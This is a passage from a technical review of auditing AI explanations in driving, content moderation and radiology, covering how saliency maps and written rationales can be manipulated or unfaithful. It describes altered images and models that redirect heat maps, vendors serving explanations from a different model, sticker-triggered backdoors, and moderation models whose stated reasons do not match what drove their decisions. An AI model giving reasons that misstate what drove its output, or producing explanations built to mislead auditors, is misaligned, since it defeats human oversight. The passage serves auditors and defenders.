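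An auditor who receives a consistency figure also needs the rule used to decide whether the text and the action match. The Uber team's rule translates each into a set of plausible behaviours (accelerate, maintain speed, slow down) and counts any overlap as agreement. At speeds of 2 to 4 metres per second, Alpamayo-R1's action was "maintain" in every case, whether the text called for speeding up or slowing down, yet some of these cases counted as agreement. A developer should report agreement separately for each instruction, along with what happens to the path when someone reverses the text.

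Almost all of this evidence comes from recorded drives, simulators and research models. PilotNet steered a test car on real roads, but *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes it as a research system. *Alpamayo-R1* also mentions tests on a vehicle. These tests are not evidence about the software in cars on sale, which may combine several models with separate safety checks.

This research does not establish whether any crash investigator or approval authority has relied on a heat map or a written reason, although Kim and Canny named insurers and law enforcement among the people who would want such explanations. Whatever vehicle approval rules require, it would be risky to rely on a log of written reasons alone after a crash. A log entry that reads "slowing for a pedestrian" proves only that the model produced those words. To find out whether the words affected the braking, an investigator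 would need the same version of the model, the recorded sensor data and the random settings used at the time, and would have to rerun the moment with different words.

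## Content moderation: image classifiers and the reasons given to users

A content moderation system decides whether a platform removes an image, restricts it (for example, by putting it behind a warning) or leaves it up. It applies a written policy and often has to judge the picture and its text together. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues counted 3,014 words in the policy of the social network Bluesky and 26,298 in Meta's. They collected 1.14 billion Bluesky posts and 11.9 million labels from the platform's moderation service between March and December 2025. Software assigns six of the nine main labels, including nudity and self-harm, and human moderators assign the other three: rude, intolerance and threat.

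Harmful posts are rare, so even a good classifier wrongly flags many harmless ones. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7 per cent harmful. The best AI model they tested found 67 per cent of the harmful posts, but 45 per cent of the posts it flagged were harmless. At those rates, it would wrongly flag roughly 15 million posts in every billion. Bluesky's own service flagged no harmless posts in the sample but found only 12 per cent of the harmful ones.

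The people who check these decisions have different levels of access to the system. Platform staff can alter a post and run the model again. Outside auditors depend on what the platform gives them, including disclosures under the EU's Digital Services Act. Researchers mostly work with public posts or classifiers that anyone can buy. The affected user sees only the post and any reason the platform sends.

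### Swapping the picture or the caption

In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) built a set of 10,000 memes to test whether a model combines picture and caption. Their illustration is a photograph of a skunk with the caption "love the way you smell today". Each is harmless alone, but together they are an insult. The insult disappears if roses replace the skunk, or if the caption on the skunk photograph becomes "skunks have a very particular smell". Annotators looked for such replacements for every hateful meme.

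Suppose a model $f$ reads the caption and ignores the picture. Then

$$f(\text{skunk},\ \text{“love the way…”}) = f(\text{roses},\ \text{“love the way…”})$$

If two memes share a caption but have different pictures and different correct labels, a model that uses only the caption must get one of them wrong. Swapping the caption instead of the picture likewise exposes a model that uses only the picture. An auditor needs both swaps, because a model that labels every meme with a skunk as an insult would pass the picture swap.

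On a test set in which half the examples were hateful, models that saw only the picture were right about 52 to 53 per cent of the time, barely better than guessing. A text-only model reached 62.8 per cent, the best combined model 69.5 per cent and trained annotators 84.7 per cent. Adding the picture therefore improved accuracy by at most a few points. These models are very old, but the same comparison works on any model that returns a label.

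### Two attribution methods with opposite answers

Hee, Lee and Chong (2022), in *On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models*, used gradients to test whether hateful meme detectors rely more on a meme's image or its text. For each meme, they summed the normalized gradients separately for the words and the image regions. For VisualBERT, a model that processes words and regions together, the average total was 7.7 for the image and 3.0 for the text. They concluded that the image contributes more.

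They also pointed out a possible cause. Each picture enters the model as 100 regions, while the average caption has 14 words. Dividing the totals by those numbers gives about 0.08 per region and 0.21 per word, so the ranking reverses when the researcher averages instead of adding.

*Text or Image?* (Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues, 2024) applied Shapley values, the game-theory rule behind SHAP, to three models including VisualBERT and found that the text contributed 83 per cent. The researchers then made harmless versions of 100 hateful memes of famous people by changing either the caption or the person. The models responded to new captions but kept the same labels when the person changed. The models' average F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 0.18 higher on the caption swaps than on the person swaps. This supports the Shapley result for these models, although a rewritten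 caption may change a meme more than a new face does.

Highlighted regions were ambiguous too. Hee and colleagues examined which parts of a picture VisualBERT linked to "dishwasher", a sexist term for women. In a hateful meme, the model linked the word to the woman in the picture, which they took as a sign that it had learned the slur. The model made the same link in a meme about ordering a dishwasher and receiving a sandwich maker, which the dataset labels non-hateful. It wrongly classified that meme as hateful, and they called the link a bias. They could distinguish the two cases only because they had the correct labels, which an auditor of a disputed post doesn't have. They also displayed only the 9 highest-ranked regions of 100 and the four attention heads (parts of the model that link words to regions) with the clearest links.

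The highlighting produced useful leads. When VisualBERT flagged a harmless meme about goat meat in Islamic countries, the attribution highlighted the word "Islamic". Replacing that word would show whether it had caused the flag.

### A bra held beside a bare chest

The best-known fault in commercial image moderation came to light without any attribution map. The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023) describes how two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through classifiers that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell to other businesses. The classifiers rated pictures of women as more sexually suggestive, or "racy", than comparable pictures of men. One of the journalists then posed for photographs himself. Microsoft's classifier gave these scores:

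| Photograph | Score for suggestiveness |
|---|---|
| Two women in underwear | 96% |
| Two men in underwear | 14% |
| A pregnant belly | 90% |
| The journalist in long trousers, bare-chested | under 22% |
| The journalist wearing a bra | 97% |
| The journalist with the bra held next to him | 99% |

The pictures of women and men in underwear differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate the feature that mattered. The three pictures of the journalist are much closer to a controlled edit. The bra raised the score by at least 75 points, even when he wasn't wearing it, so the classifier was responding to the garment and not to how much it covered. A heat map would probably have highlighted the bra or the chest, and an auditor could easily have accepted either as a sensible region for this classifier to use.

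The experiment tested one man with one garment and included no comparison photograph of him holding a shirt. The bra also can't explain the score for the pregnant belly, or why Microsoft's classifier was 82 per cent confident that a US National Cancer Institute picture of a breast examination was "explicitly sexual in nature". Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer replied that initial results did not suggest disproportionately more false positives for women. Settling that question would require error rates on a large set of matched photographs.

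The effect on users is less certain. On LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, the photograph of the two women got 8 views in an hour and the one of the two men got 655. The journalists suspected that the platform had limited the reach of the women's photograph because of a score like the one they had measured, but two posts are too few to establish that. If a platform limits a post without telling the user, the user can't appeal the decision or examine the reason for it.

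### Heat maps from detectors of AI-generated images

Online marketplaces approve refunds based on customers' photographs, which gives people a motive to generate fake ones. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector for such fakes and asked whether a heat map could justify rejecting a refund. Their first detector scored 0.9999 on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.09. But the genuine photographs were WebP files and the generated ones were JPEGs. When the researchers converted the generated test images to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254, which showed that the detector had relied partly on the file format.

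The researchers' first repair made the problem worse, but the usual test didn't reveal this. They converted only the generated training images, and the retrained detector scored 0.9976 on converted files. On generated images in their original format, its median estimated probability that an image was fake was 0.0004. Applying the same final conversion to both real and generated images raised the score on original files to 0.892.

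File compression affects the whole picture, so a heat map has no particular place to mark it. Kuturin and colleagues therefore tested whether blurring the areas a map ranked highest lowered the detector's score more than blurring random areas. On the repaired detector, 12 of 17 kinds of map beat random blurring on photographs with a local AI edit, and 8 did on fully generated images. No version of Grad-CAM beat it on either set. On the earlier detector, which called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, no map beat random blurring. A vendor's evidence for a map on one version of a detector may therefore not hold for the next version.

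Whether a map's brightest point fell inside the edited area was no guide either. A plain edge detector put it there 65.0 per cent of the time, and none of the attribution methods that returned a map for all the photographs did better.

Some researchers still show Grad-CAM maps for detectors of AI-generated images. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) presents them as qualitative illustrations, not complete explanations. *SFLD* (2025) shows that an existing detector's map concentrates on the main object, and links this to a bias towards the picture's content. A moderator could find the same map reassuring, since most people look at the main object first.

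There is no known published case of an attribution map misleading an auditor of a deployed moderation system. Kuturin and colleagues didn't test moderators, so the danger is inferred from how the maps and detectors behave.

### The policy's reason and the model's reason

Suppose a marketplace rejects a fake photograph and tells the customer that it doesn't accept AI-generated images. That reason is correct, but the detector may have flagged the image because it was a JPEG. If so, it would also reject a genuine photograph saved as a JPEG, and the marketplace would give that customer the same reason.

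An explanation of the policy names a rule and the content that breaks it, while an explanation of the model's computation identifies what changed the output. A user needs only the policy explanation to appeal, because a human reviewer can compare the picture with the rule without knowing anything about the model. To predict which other posts the model will get wrong, an auditor also needs to know what it relied on.

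*ConsisGuard* (2026), a study of models that screen text, requires both that the written rationale be based on the policy and that the decision follow from the rationale. Other evaluations measure something closer to plausibility. For example, *Learn Before You Judge* (2026) scores explanations of hateful memes on qualities such as readability, persuasiveness and agreement with a human rationale.

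In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found that small, older models sometimes gave false reasons for correct labels. GPT-4o mini correctly flagged a racist meme about Black children, but its explanation objected to a harmless phrase from the meme's template and left out the reference to a shooting range. LLaVA correctly flagged another meme but cited a phrase that wasn't in it. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the models decided for the wrong reasons. This conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a model could react to the hateful phrase and then describe its decision badly. Deleting that phrase and asking again would help show whether the model had reacted to it.

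In some systems, one component makes the decision and another produces the readable evidence. *UNIVID* (2026) describes a video moderation system whose first filter uses embeddings, lists of numbers that summarize a video, while written captions provide evidence of violations. A caption can accurately describe a violation without having affected the filter's decision.

### Does the stated reason change the decision?

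Majumdar and colleagues asked models to quote the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their decisions. Two of the models each left about half of the 177 rules uncited. When they chose different labels for a post, each tended to cite the rules for its own label. This would happen whether the rule led the model to the label or the model picked the label first and then found a rule to match.

Changing the policy text gives better evidence. When the researchers varied how much of the policy they supplied, 95 to 96 per cent of a model's decisions stayed the same. That figure makes the models look less responsive to the policy than they were, because many of the posts were obviously harmless. Adding the detailed rules roughly halved the share of random posts that models flagged. A direct test would be to delete or reverse the rule that a model had cited, but the researchers did not do this.

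*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the picture and text of each case fixed and varied the audience (general or children) and the purpose (such as medical or educational), which can change the correct outcome. The best of ten models got every version right in only 35.4 per cent of cases, compared with 84.2 per cent for human experts. If a model makes one correct decision and cites a fitting rule, that is therefore weak evidence that it applies the rule.

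Some models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, studied one that screens the requests and replies of AI assistants rather than platform posts. Regenerating the reasoning changed only 2.5 per cent of its verdicts on text and 7.8 per cent of those on images. The new reasoning may often have made the same argument as the old, so inserting an opposing argument, as researchers did with driving models, would be a stronger test. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a text model's verdict was fixed before the reasoning began.

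An auditor can also edit the evidence that a reason mentions. Ding, Vasa and colleagues (2026), in *EDCT-Bench*, describe a procedure for doing this:

1. Ask the model a question about an image, then ask it to explain its answer.
2. List the visual details that the explanation cites.
3. Edit one of them, and check that the rest of the image has hardly changed.
4. Ask again, and check whether the new answer and explanation fit the edited image.

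In one example, a model cited a racket's strings to explain its answer. When the researchers replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still mentioned strings. To pass the test, a model can keep its answer if other evidence supports it, but its explanation must stop citing the removed feature. The best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, passed 60 per cent of the time. None of the images came from content moderation, and a pass means only that this edit revealed no inconsistency.

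Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues (2025) made 1,510 pairs of images for *SafetyPairs*. In each pair, an edit removes only the feature that breaks a moderation policy. GPT-4o classified 63.1 per cent of the images correctly, and the most common error across models was to call both images in a pair safe. Auditors who generate such edits should inspect them, because an automatic check rejected 72 per cent of the attempts in this study and people then rejected 23 per cent of the rest.

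Changing only the parts of an image that a reason mentions can't reveal a cue that the reason leaves out. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found that models rarely mention subtle image cues that bias their answers. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests for such omissions by changing the image first, then checking whether the explanation mentions the change that altered the prediction. If a platform had removed the photograph of the journalist beside the bra and cited only nudity, this check would have caught the failure to mention the bra, because his bare chest alone had scored under 22 per cent.

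## Maps changed on purpose: why it is possible and what protects an auditor

The misleading maps and reasons in the cases so far appear to have been accidental, but a vendor that wants the hospital's approval could produce a reassuring map on purpose. Explanation manipulation means deliberately changing an image or a model so that the explanation changes while the predictions stay nearly the same. Altered images and altered models call for different precautions.

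### Small changes to an image

In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) altered photographs to make each one's map look like the map of an unrelated photograph. They altered 100 photographs for each of six attribution methods, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP, and a person could hardly see the changes. A picture of a dog, for instance, ended up with the map of a cat. The network still put every altered picture in its original class, and its output typically changed by about 0.001. The results were comparable on three other networks, including DenseNet-121, the design used in several of the chest X-ray audits.

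Their explanation is geometric. All the images that get exactly the same pneumonia score form a surface in the space of possible images, and the gradient at any image is at a right angle to that surface. A small step along the surface leaves the score unchanged. It also barely changes the gradient's direction if the surface is nearly flat, but can change it a lot if the surface bends sharply.

An image of two pixels is enough to see this. Let the score be

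$$S(x_1,x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

which equals the brighter of the two pixels. At $(1,\,0.99)$ the score is 1 and the gradient is $(1,0)$, so the map gives all the importance to the first pixel. At $(0.99,\,1)$ the score is still 1, but the gradient is $(0,1)$. Changing each pixel by 0.01 has moved the whole map from one pixel to the other, and neither map contains a calculation error.

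For networks with smooth functions in place of ReLUs, Dombrowski and colleagues proved a limit on the effect:

$$\lVert h(p) - h(q)\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p,q)$$

Here $h$ is the gradient map scaled to length 1, $d(p,q)$ is the distance between two images along the surface of equal score, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the sharpest curvature nearby. A ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at kinks, where the curvature is unbounded, so the formula doesn't limit how much the map can change there. The experiments suggest that someone who has the network's weights can easily find misleading alterations, though sharp curvature doesn't prove that one exists for every image.

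### Chest X-rays with redirected maps

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, ran this kind of test on chest X-rays. They trained two networks on CheXpert images to recognize five findings, such as fluid around the lungs. They then altered test images to pull each map towards a square in the top right corner while keeping the predictions the same. The AUC stayed at 0.88 for every method. The table gives the average similarity (SSIM) of the new maps for DenseNet-121. The XRAI method scores whole regions.

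| Method | Similarity to the original map | Similarity to the corner square |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times input | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| XRAI | 0.48 | 0.83 |

Every method's maps ended up closer to the square than to the originals. A similarity of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the maps of two unrelated films would be, but the right-hand column leaves little doubt that the alteration worked.

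Zhang and colleagues also did the reverse, altering films so that the predictions flipped while the maps stayed in place. The AUC fell from 0.88 to between 0.01 and 0.05, so the networks nearly always ranked a film with the finding below one without it. The maps' similarity to the originals was still 0.76 to 0.88. On one film, the estimated probability of atelectasis dropped from 67.1 to 2 per cent while the highlighting stayed in much the same place, so a radiologist who used the map to check the score would have had no warning. Both tests led to similar conclusions for a network trained on brain MRI scans from a set of 7,022 images.

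After practising on 150 labelled pairs of films, two radiologists then tried to pick out the altered film in 270 pairs, each made up of an original and its altered copy. The radiologist with two years of postdoctoral experience in chest imaging was right on 63 pairs, and the one with 15 years of experience was right on 121. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the alterations are hard to spot and suggest that experience helps.

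Guessing would give about 135 correct answers, so neither reader beat chance and the claim about experience has little support. One reader's score of 63 is also far below what guessing would give. Unless that reader left many pairs unanswered, the films must have looked different, and the reader mistook the originals for the altered copies. The study does show that neither radiologist could reliably identify the altered film, which is what matters to a hospital.

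The evidence about commercial software is weaker. Zhang and colleagues had no access to the internals of a vendor's research prototype, so they used their own networks to alter films and then submitted those films to the prototype. Its average AUC fell by 8.6 per cent, a much smaller effect than on their own networks, while its maps barely changed (similarity above 0.88). They report no attempt to redirect the prototype's maps. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023), a survey of the field, reports that other researchers have redirected maps without access to a model's internals. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) found the same weakness in vision-language models.

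### Two models that agree on every real image

A reviewer can avoid altered films by choosing the films, but this doesn't help if someone has altered the model.

Suppose two pixels, $a$ and $b$, have the same value in every real X-ray. One model computes the score $S = a$ and another computes $S = b$. They give the same score on every real X-ray, but their gradient maps are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. An auditor therefore can't tell which model the vendor has installed by checking scores on real X-rays, however many they use.

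The same trick can hide a spurious cue. Let $a$ and $b$ lie in the lung, and let $t$ be 1 if the film carries a hospital tag and 0 if not. Compare

$$S_1 = t, \qquad S_2 = t + 10a - 10b$$

Because $a = b$ on every real film, both scores equal $t$, and both models diagnose pneumonia from the tag alone. The gradient map of $S_1$ highlights only the tag. If the display drops the signs, each lung pixel in the map of $S_2$ is ten times as bright as the tag. The reviewer would see a bright lung and perhaps a faint mark in the corner.

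Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved a general version. They assume that real images lie on a $d$-dimensional surface inside a $D$-dimensional space, with one dimension per pixel, and that $d$ is much smaller than $D$. Roughly, $d$ counts the independent ways real images vary, such as the patient's size or the exposure. The assumption is plausible for X-rays because their neighbouring pixels are so alike, but it remains a conjecture for most collections of images.

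Under this assumption, and with a limit on the size of the gradient, take any classifier and any target map. A second classifier then exists that gives the same output everywhere on the surface of real images, and whose own map $\tilde h$ nearly matches the target $h^t$. With all map values rescaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5,

$$\frac1D\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(\tilde h_i - h^t_i\big)^2 \;\le\; \frac dD$$

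The proof covers plain gradients, gradient times input and one version of LRP. The bound holds because agreement on real images fixes the gradient in only $d$ directions, with a squared error of at most 1 in each, and the gradient can match the target exactly in the other $D-d$ directions.

A grey image 224 pixels wide and high has $D = 50{,}176$. If real films vary in 40 independent ways, the average squared error is at most

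$$\frac{40}{50{,}176} \approx 0.0008$$

Two maps of unrelated random values in the same range would differ by about 0.17, roughly 200 times as much. Agreement with real films therefore barely constrains the overall map.

However, the bound is on an average over the whole map, which a small detail barely changes. A blank map differs from one with a single bright patch of 12 by 12 pixels by only 0.0007, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a manipulator could draw or erase something as small as a tag. It also proves that a suitable classifier exists, but not that training can find it.

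Anders and colleagues trained classifiers on three collections of small pictures, altering them so that their explanation maps would show the number 42. On test images, the maps had a similarity of about 0.8 with this target, while accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. A single altered model produced misleading maps with plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes models that were altered only in their gradients and lost no accuracy, but whose SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps also became uninterpretable. Baniecki and Biecek list an earlier experiment in which Heo and colleagues altered models for full-sized ImageNet photographs rather than small pictures.

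An auditor therefore cannot verify a map by checking that predictions match. If a vendor computes its maps on one copy of the detector and installs another, proof that the two copies agree on 10,000 films doesn't establish that the maps apply to the installed one. The randomization tests wouldn't expose an altered model either, because its misleading map depends on the trained weights.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar problem when a simple model is used to explain a complex one. Fairwashing means using explanations to make an unfair model look fair. On four sets of personal records, such as credit and criminal histories, the simple models were less than half as unfair as the originals but still agreed with them on more than 81 per cent of cases in the worst set and 96 per cent in the best. Agreement was about as high for people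 the simple models had not been built to explain, so checking agreement on new cases wouldn't reveal the deception.

### Smoothing and adversarial training

Smoothing follows directly from the curvature argument. If softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU, replaces the ReLU in the example of the brighter pixel, the gradient becomes

$$(s,\;1-s), \qquad s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(x_1-x_2)}}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means a rounder curve. With $\beta = 1000$, the small change in the two pixels still moves the map from almost $(1,0)$ to almost $(0,1)$. With $\beta = 1$, it moves the map only from $(0.5025,\,0.4975)$ to $(0.4975,\,0.5025)$.

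Dombrowski and colleagues recommend a value around 1. The original network still makes the predictions, and the rounded copy only produces the map. In their tests, this recovered the original maps of altered photographs, and the smoothed maps were much harder to redirect, even for an attacker who knew about the smoothing. SmoothGrad did about as well but needed 10 to 50 times as much computation.

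Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations*, object that a map from a rounded copy explains a different network from the one that makes the decision. SmoothGrad avoids that objection but gave little protection in the radiology study, where its maps kept a similarity of 0.51 with the originals, compared with 0.47 for plain gradients. The amount of noise may explain the difference between the two studies. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) offers a variant of SmoothGrad with a mathematical guarantee against altered images, but not against altered models.

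Developers can also build resistance into the network. In adversarial training, software keeps altering the training images to cause errors, and the network learns to classify them correctly anyway. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that this made maps concentrate on fewer pixels and change less under random noise. On all three image collections, however, the maps became less stable relative to changes in the network's output. Accuracy on ImageNette, a collection of photographs, fell from 96.3 to 70.8 per cent. Blurring the feature maps inside the network restored some of the stability but lowered accuracy on ImageNette to 66.6 per cent. Few hospitals would accept such a large loss of accuracy for steadier maps. Steadiness under random noise is also a weaker property than resistance to a deliberate change.

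The cleaner look of these maps can also mislead. The 65 people in a study by Bhusal and colleagues rated the maps from blurred, adversarially trained networks as more trustworthy. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) proved for a simple kind of network that adversarial training acts much like a penalty on the total size of the gradient, which pushes many of the gradient's entries towards zero. A detector that relied on a hospital tag could therefore also have a tidy map.

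*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes training methods designed specifically to keep maps stable. With these methods, the maps changed much less when someone altered the image. Such training can protect a hospital from an outsider who tampers with films, but the vendor controls the training and can leave it out if it wants a misleading map.

### Keeping only the directions found in real data

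Anders and colleagues proposed a defence against altered models that removes the part of the map that real images leave undetermined. In the example with the tag, the gradient of $S_2$ with respect to $(t,a,b)$ is $(1,10,-10)$. On real films $a$ and $b$ only ever rise and fall together, so the only directions that occur are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$. Projecting the gradient onto these gives

$$(1,\,10,\,-10)\;\longrightarrow\;(1,\,0,\,0)$$

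The glow over the lung disappears and the tag remains.

With real images, an auditor has to estimate the directions. Anders and colleagues estimated them from the most similar training images, or with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. After projection, the maps of the original and altered models looked alike, and the projected maps were considerably harder to manipulate, even when the altered model was trained specifically to change them. The estimate took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. Newer hardware would be faster, but an X-ray has far more pixels, and the auditor would also need a large set of representative X-rays.

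A projected map can't show which pixel a model uses, because it is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for both $S = a$ and $S = b$. It does show how the score responds to the ways real films differ, which is usually what a reviewer wants to know.

LIME and SHAP need a similar repair, because an altered model can recognize the images with hidden parts that these methods use and behave well only on those. Baniecki and Biecek describe defences that fill the hidden parts with realistic values or discard abnormal inputs, mostly tested on tables of data. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes a way to score explanations. In a simulated attack of this kind, the correct explanation always scored higher than the misleading ones. Such a score helps an auditor only if one of the explanations being compared is correct.

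### Comparing several methods

An alteration aimed at one attribution method may not work on another. Rieger and Hansen altered images to redirect their guided backpropagation maps and found that the LRP maps of the same images changed much less. A reviewer who picks a method the vendor didn't expect therefore has a fair chance of noticing that the maps disagree.

The researchers then averaged the maps from plain gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP, and attacked the average on 100 images. The correlation with the target map rose by 0.54, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for attacks on single methods. When they tried to erase the centre of the map, the average kept 14 per cent of its original importance there, compared with 1 to 6 per cent for the single methods. Averaging helped, but an attacker who knew about it could still remove most of what the map should have shown.

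Comparing attribution methods is less useful when the model itself has been altered. Rieger and Hansen note that when Heo and colleagues changed a network's weights, the effect carried over to every method they considered. Rieger and Hansen designed their own defence only for altered images. Zhang and colleagues warn that several methods can agree on a film while none of them is faithful. Disagreement doesn't prove tampering either, because attribution methods often disagree on untouched models.

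### The access an auditor needs

An auditor who can only send queries to a vendor's server is in the weakest position. Baniecki and Biecek describe work by Le Merrer and Trédan on a company that answers each query with an explanation taken from a different, innocent-looking model. Asking for more explanations cannot, in theory, stop the company from hiding its real reasons, and in experiments, catching the company took an impractical number of queries. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), another survey, adds that a company can hide bias even when its predictions are public, if the auditor relies on explanations calculated after training and doesn't inspect the model.

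The hospital reviewer should therefore run the explanations on the deployed model. Whether the vendor has to allow this is a legal and contractual matter, but technically the reviewer needs:

- the weights of the version the hospital will install, the code that prepares the films, and a checksum (a short code calculated from a file) to confirm later that nobody has swapped the model;
- films from the hospital's own archive, in their original format, which the vendor has not handled;
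- attribution software and settings that the reviewer chooses, with the signed and unmasked values;
- the training films or a comparable set, if the reviewer wants to project the maps.

If the films must come from outside, software may catch some alterations. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports unusually high detection rates on radiology images for a method that looks for differences in the model's predictions. The method could have more difficulty catching an alteration that changes the map but not the prediction.

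With this access, the reviewer can rule out a retouched map, a doctored film and a substituted model. The reviewer can't rule out a model trained to produce a misleading map, because the reviewer's own software will correctly reproduce that map. Measuring the model's output directly avoids this problem. In the example with the tag, removing the tag lowers the score of $S_2$ by 1, however strongly the map highlights the lung.

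Hidden triggers are harder to deal with. Viering and colleagues built a network whose Grad-CAM maps changed only when a particular sticker appeared in the image. An auditor who tested only images without the sticker would find nothing wrong. Baniecki and Biecek list such backdoors among the attacks that published defences don't clearly address.

### Motives and known cases

A vendor has the most obvious motive to manipulate the maps, because it gains from the approval, and it has the means because it controls the weights. Anders and colleagues imagine a bank whose loan model relies on gender but whose explanations point to income and taxes. Outsiders have less to gain. Babadi and Karimipour suggest that someone could shift the map on a pneumonia X-ray to make a doctor doubt a correct diagnosis, but anyone who can tamper with the X-ray could often do more harm by changing the diagnosis.

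The attacks that Baniecki and Biecek catalogue are researchers' experiments, mostly on public datasets. The later studies of radiology and vision-language models also report no real-world cases. This is only weak evidence that nobody has manipulated maps in practice, because a successful manipulation leaves the model's accuracy almost unchanged, and an auditor who accepts the vendor's maps would have no reason to check for it.

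Still, a vendor rarely needs anything so elaborate. Picking the most convincing of several maps, or blanking out a corner that would raise questions, takes less work than retraining a model and is easier to defend if someone finds out. The hospital reviewer should expect selective evidence more often than a manipulated model, and can guard against it with little extra work by choosing the films and running the software independently. Projection takes enough work that it is better kept for cases where the reviewer has a specific reason for suspicion, such as a map that keeps highlighting the lung while the score changes with the tag.

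## Testing a suspected cue by editing the image

If the hospital reviewer suspects that the pneumonia detector relies on a hospital tag, the most direct check is to paste the tag onto films that don't have one and see whether the diagnoses change. DeGrave and colleagues did a similar test by swapping markers between COVID-19 films. Adebayo and colleagues also edited images for their spurious score, and other researchers erased objects from driving scenes.

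### The procedure

1. Name the cue, and decide in advance how large a change would count as a failure. "Irrelevant information" is too vague to test. "The metal marker in the upper left corner raises the pneumonia score" is specific enough.
2. Choose films without the cue from every site and patient group that the detector will serve. If many films already carry the cue, removing it from them provides another test.
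3. Make the edit and change as little else as possible. A marker copied from a real film, at its usual size and position, is better than a drawn one. Save the original and edited films in the same format, because a detector may respond to the file format alone.
4. Make a control edit by pasting a random patch of equal size elsewhere on the original film, using the same software.
5. Run all three versions through the installed model and record the change in score and in diagnosis.
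6. Repeat the test by patient group and site.

### A worked audit of 200 films

Suppose the reviewer tests 200 films, each from a different patient, and counts a flip whenever an edit changes the diagnosis:

| | Random patch flips the diagnosis | Random patch doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Marker flips the diagnosis | 4 | 42 |
| Marker doesn't | 2 | 152 |

The marker flips 46 films (23 per cent) and the random patch flips 6 (3 per cent), a difference of 20 percentage points. The four films that flip with either edit cancel out. They were probably close to the threshold, so that almost any disturbance would have flipped them. Because both edits use the same films, the standard error depends on the 42 films that only the marker flips and the 2 that only the patch flips:

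$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{200}\sqrt{42 + 2 - \frac{(42-2)^2}{200}} = \frac{\sqrt{36}}{200} = 0.03$$

The 95 per cent interval is $20 \pm 1.96 \times 3$, or about 14 to 26 points. The marker therefore changes far more diagnoses than a random patch does, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Even if the marker had changed no diagnoses in the 200 films, the reviewer couldn't conclude that it never does. If the marker changes a proportion $p$ of diagnoses, the chance of seeing no changes in 200 films is $(1-p)^{200}$, which is still about 5 per cent when $p$ is 1.5 per cent. In a hospital network that puts the marker on 50,000 films a year, that rate would mean about 750 changed diagnoses a year.

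Counting flips also misses smaller effects. If the marker adds 1 to the log odds of pneumonia and the threshold is 0.5, it flips the diagnosis only for films that originally scored between 0.27 and 0.5. A film that scored 0.83 rises to 0.93, and its diagnosis doesn't change. The number of flips therefore depends on how many films score near the threshold, so the reviewer should also report the average change in log odds.

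An average over all sites can hide a large problem at one site. If the 200 films came equally from four hospitals, a difference of 20 points overall could mean 80 points at one hospital and none at the other three. But each hospital has only 50 films, so its intervals are about twice as wide, and zero flips at one hospital would still be consistent with a true rate of almost 6 per cent. Testing five cues at four hospitals also produces 20 intervals, and about one of them would exclude zero by chance if no cue mattered. The reviewer should confirm any surprising result on new films.

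### Traces of the edit

Pasting a marker into an image is easy, but removing something leaves a hole that software has to fill, and the model may respond to the filling. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) used unusually careful controls for this problem when testing whether vision-language models use the image to answer questions such as "Is there a polyp?"

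Gurram took 219 images in which experts had outlined a lesion, and used software to erase each lesion and fill the gap. The control edit used the same shape and the same software elsewhere in the image and left the lesion intact. Another control altered a ring that began two pixels outside the lesion, in case a model responded to any edit near that spot. The main measure is a difference between two rates, as in the audit of 200 films:

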